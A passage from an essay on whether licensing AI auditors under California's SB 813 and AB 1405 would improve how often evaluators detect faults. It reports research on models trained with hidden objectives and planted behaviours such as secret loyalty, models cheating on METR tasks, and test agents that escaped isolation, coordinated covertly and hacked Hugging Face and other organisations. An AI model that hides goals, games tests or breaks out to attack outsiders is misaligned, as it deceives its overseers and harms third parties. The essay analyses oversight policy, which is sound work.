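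SB 813 may demand more. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes verifiers as organisations with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The state has not yet decided how organisations must demonstrate that expertise. An earlier version of the bill would have had a commission develop standards for how auditors assess AI systems, but in the version that passed, the agency convenes working groups to help identify standards.

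Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a company sued over harm from its model can cite an audit, which is relevant to the case but does not settle it. Other laws create demand for audits more directly. Under Illinois' SB 315, large developers must have annual audits from 2028. California's SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

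California may soon go further. In November the state published recommendations that it drew up with outside experts. Licensed verifiers would turn state standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to models, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical expertise. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

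### Credentials for people, organisations and methods

People use "certified" for three quite different things in this field:

| What someone certifies | Nearest example in AI | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A person's knowledge | ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit certificate | Whether the person finds faults at work |
| An organisation's staff, procedures and independence | Designation under SB 813 | Whether its tests work |
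| A test method's ability to find known faults | Trials on models with planted behaviours | Whether a given evaluator uses the method well |

ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, launched its certificate in 2025 for people who already hold an audit qualification. Candidates sit a multiple-choice exam. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard also from 2025, covers firms that certify a company's system for managing AI. Both are sensible ways of checking that an auditor understands governance, documentation and risk, but neither requires anyone to find a hidden fault in a model.

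The ultrasonic trials suggested that a skilled examiner using a poor method can still miss a lot, so the method needs separate attention. This problem is probably worse in AI evaluation, because its methods are newer and change faster.

Accrediting organisations has a different weakness, because an evaluation firm may use its best team to pass the state's test and then send other people to do the work. The duty in AB 1405 to assign a competent team addresses this in principle, and a regulator could enforce it by testing teams drawn at random from the firm's staff.

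### How access affected an auditing game

In the four-factor model of inspection, evaluators can only catch problems in the part of a system they examine. Which parts of an AI system they can examine depends a lot on their access. Ordinary access lets them send a model prompts and read the answers, while deeper access lets them search the training data or study the model's internal workings.

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. They first used invented documents to teach it that reward models had 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that the training had never rewarded, so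 it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into more interpretable pieces. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, did not find the objective.

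This fits the view that access matters more than credentials, but the trial was very small. If access had made no difference and three of the four teams were going to succeed, there was still a one-in-four chance that the team with the least access would be the one to fail. Three successes out of three are also compatible, at the usual 5% standard, with a true success rate as low as 37%. The training data also contained documents describing the preferences that the model had learned to exploit. Searching a real developer's data might help less, because it might not contain such documents.

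The researchers did not compare people with and without credentials either, so the trial can't show that a certificate wouldn't have helped the fourth team. But a course probably couldn't have made up for the data they didn't have.

### Larger trials and automated auditors

Later trials used AI systems as auditors, which makes it practical to repeat an investigation many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025) gave an automated investigator the same model the four teams had examined. A single investigation identified the hidden objective 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. A different agent that searched broadly for strange behaviour found seven of ten quirks planted in a set of test models.

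These agents ran on models now more than a year old, so agents running on today's models would probably do better. The more lasting result is the difference between the results of one attempt and many. Someone who certified the agent after a single lucky run would have badly overestimated it.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection for *AuditBench*, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to the user. The models don't admit to the behaviour when an evaluator asks directly. The researchers gave an automated investigator different sets of tools and counted how often it found the behaviour with each set.

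Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator. Tools for looking inside the model were sometimes useful, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts and read replies. This complicates the lesson of the earlier game. Deeper access gives evaluators more to examine, but they also have to know how to use it. An evaluator who has never used a sparse autoencoder may gain nothing from permission to run one, and training could help with that.

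These collections are the closest thing AI has to the cracked pipes of the ultrasonic trials, and a state could use something like them as an exam. But even 56 models make a short exam. They share 14 planted behaviours, with four models for each, and models with the same behaviour are not independent questions, so the exam is closer to 14 questions long. An evaluator who found all 14 behaviours could still have a true detection rate of only 81%, by the same 5% standard. The exam would also need models without planted faults, to catch evaluators who report faults that aren't there, and new behaviours, because candidates could study the published ones.

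### When evaluators disagree about the score

Some evaluators will examine the right thing and still not know what they have found. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

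The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one. Counting a cheated task as a success raises the estimate, although the model never showed that it could do the work properly. Counting it as a failure lowers the estimate, but the model might have completed the task honestly without the option to cheat. If a safety rule took effect at 40 hours, two equally skilled evaluators with identical data could disagree about whether it applied.

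A credential could lead evaluators to use the same scoring rule. Their results would be easier to compare, but they could all still be wrong in the same direction. To learn which rule is better, someone has to validate the rules, for example by removing opportunities to cheat and checking which rule's estimate is closer to what the model can then do.

Training does have a role at an earlier stage, when someone has to notice the cheating. An evaluator who looks only at the final score would count a cheated task as a success without realising there was a choice to make. Evaluators can be taught to read the model's working and recognise common ways of gaming a test, and a practical exam could cover both skills.

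### Evaluations that attacked real organisations

Several of the worst AI incidents of 2026 began as tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the next month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

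On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations went back to April and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

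These were failures of test set-up. They harmed outsiders and also put the results in doubt, because a model that can reach the open internet isn't taking the test the evaluators designed. METR thought the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

California's registry would probably not have covered these tests. Under AB 1405, an AI auditor assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so a developer's staff can test their own model without registering. An outside firm running a hacking test might not be conducting a covered audit either.

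A credential for the people who run cyber evaluations could have covered the problem, but only if it included a practical exam. Almost any candidate would correctly answer a written question about whether a test environment should be isolated. Checking that the isolation works is harder. An examiner could give candidates an environment with a hidden connection to the outside and see whether they find it before they start the test.

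Certifying the evaluation environment might be more reliable than certifying the evaluator. Before each evaluation, a harmless program could try to reach an outside address, contact other agents and read the scoring system. If it succeeded at any of these, the evaluation would not start. Running this check would not require a credential, so it would still work when no qualified person was available.

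### Whether evaluators report what they find

An evaluator who recognises a problem still has to report it to someone who will act. Developers usually choose and pay their evaluators, and can decline to invite them back. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, as saying evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

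Evaluators can depend on developers for more than fees. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An inquiry on that scale might have been impossible if OpenAI had refused to help. The findings were not flattering to OpenAI, so it would be unfair to infer that the credits softened them.

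Among the factory auditors, who paid for the audit made more difference than an extra training course. If AI evaluators respond similarly, changing who pays them would increase the number of reported problems more than another certificate would. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. California's November recommendations include having state officials consider assigning evaluations. If evaluations were assigned, developers could no longer pick a lenient firm.

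A licence could help here even if it doesn't make evaluators more knowledgeable. If the state can revoke it for weak independence, an evaluator who is too friendly risks losing it. That only works if the state can find out about the friendliness, which is one reason the recommendation about unredacted findings matters.

### The case for credentials

The simplest argument for credentials is that some knowledge is easy to teach and risky to lack. An AI evaluator who doesn't know that models sometimes cheat on tests, or that a supposedly closed environment can leak, could overlook a warning sign as basic as the rust at Davis-Besse. A short compulsory course would at least reduce the number of evaluators who have never heard of these problems.

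I think the people who test the most advanced models already know all this, so for now the benefit would go mostly to newcomers. But the number of newcomers is likely to grow. Once laws require annual audits, developers will need many more auditors than exist now, and some of the new firms will have little experience with AI.

Supporters also want a common procedure. If two evaluators test the same model in different ways, regulators can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or the evaluators. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and it's unclear how many are. But evaluators who all use the same procedure will tend to miss the same things, as the experiment with software students suggested. A compromise would be to require a few common tests and leave evaluators time to look for problems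 in their own way.

Accountability is perhaps the most underrated benefit. Under AB 1405, auditors must keep the documents behind their results for ten years, and each auditor has a registration number. If a model that passed an audit is later found to behave dangerously, someone could trace who examined it, with what access and by what method. Over time, these records could provide data on missed faults by type of auditor, which the NRC has never assembled for its inspectors.

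By default, a researcher would have nothing to match, because the auditor gives its report to the company it audited and keeps the supporting documents. The November recommendation that verifiers give regulators unredacted findings would solve part of this problem, as would Siegel-Singh's suggestion that evaluators share their results for other evaluators to judge.

### The case against credentials

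AI changes faster than exam syllabuses do. Albergotti's Semafor column *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (2026) argues that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues more carefully that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. It also notes that some risks of advanced AI have gone from hypothetical to documented in about a year. An exam written in 2025 might have given little space to agents that break out of a test and attack somebody else's computers.

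This objection is stronger against some kinds of credential than others. Knowing how to provoke a particular model into bad behaviour may be worthless in a year, but knowing how to estimate a false-alarm rate, check isolation or record what you didn't test will stay useful much longer. An exam that uses planted faults is also easier to update than a syllabus, because researchers can train new test models as new behaviours appear. For AI evaluators, a practical retest every year would make more sense than a refresher course every three years like the NRC's.

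Requiring credentials could also shut out good evaluators. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn in their guidelines that evaluating AI properly takes expertise in subjects ranging from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health. A psychiatrist who spots that a chatbot is encouraging delusions may not want an auditing certificate. If a requirement removed a quarter of the available evaluators, and the number of evaluations fell in proportion, the rest would have to find a third more problems per evaluation to keep the total the same.

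The law partly avoids this problem because it requires a team to be competent collectively. The psychiatrist can work under a registered auditor without holding a credential. Independent researchers who find faults on their own initiative also seem to fall outside the registry, as long as they don't sell or conduct covered audits. The risk would increase if developers gave access only to licensed firms, because a small group with good ideas and no licence would then be limited by its access, like the fourth team in the auditing game.

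Perhaps the most worrying objection is that registration could give false assurance. Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public hearings, reports that a California Chamber of Commerce witness called AB 1405 premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. The witness warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. The chamber represents businesses that may prefer fewer rules, but the argument is strong regardless of who makes it. A company might display a registration number as evidence of safety, despite the notice on the state's website.

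False assurance can reduce detection as well as mislead the public. Suppose an evaluator without a credential finds 50% of faults and one with a credential finds 55%. A developer that used to hire two uncredentialed evaluators now feels safe hiring one with a credential. If the two missed faults independently, they would have found 75% between them, so detection falls by 20 percentage points even though the credentialed evaluator is better than either of them alone. In practice, two evaluators share blind spots and would find less than 75%, but detection still falls if they would have found more than 55%.

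The obvious remedy is to publish what a credential does and doesn't show, including detection rates where they exist. AB 1405 already requires audit reports to list anything within their scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access, which is a useful start. A reader who learns that the auditor never saw the training data can discount a clean result. But O'Shaughnessy warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a legal requirement. A list of gaps helps readers see when a company has done only the minimum, but it doesn't require the company to do more.

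### Which credentials should raise detection

How much credentials would help depends largely on how California defines "demonstrated expertise". If verifiers have to find planted faults in unfamiliar models, with the tools, access and time they'll have in real evaluations, I'd expect designated organisations to find noticeably more than others. Much of the gain would come from excluding weak teams. Nobody knows whether AI evaluators vary as much as the ultrasonic teams did, but I'd be surprised if they varied less, because the field is younger and its methods are less settled.

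This prediction has two conditions. First, verifiers must get the same access in their work as they had in the test, since someone who passed with access to training data may do no better than an unlicensed competitor without it. Second, the test must include enough faults, perhaps about 60, as for cracks. Examining 60 test models would be hard for a small human team. An automated auditor could do it easily, but the result would apply only to the version of the auditor that the state tested.

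By contrast, registration alone should have almost no effect on what evaluators recognise, though its independence rules may make them somewhat more willing to report what they find. A certificate based on a written exam should help beginners avoid elementary errors, but among experienced evaluators I expect an effect closer to that of the factory auditors' courses, a few per cent at most. Accreditation based on a firm's procedures and staff CVs would probably improve detection about as little, except at firms whose procedures were already bad.

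In Region II, qualified inspectors arrived together with longer hours and a new procedure, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of qualification. Checking these predictions would be just as hard if California licensed verifiers and gave them better access at the same time. They would almost certainly report more problems, but nobody could tell how much the licence contributed. The state could avoid this by testing licensed and unlicensed evaluators on the same set of planted faults, with the same access and the same number of days. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813 describes a standard that would have required "demonstrable outcomes" from AI systems, and it would be reasonable to require them from verifiers too.
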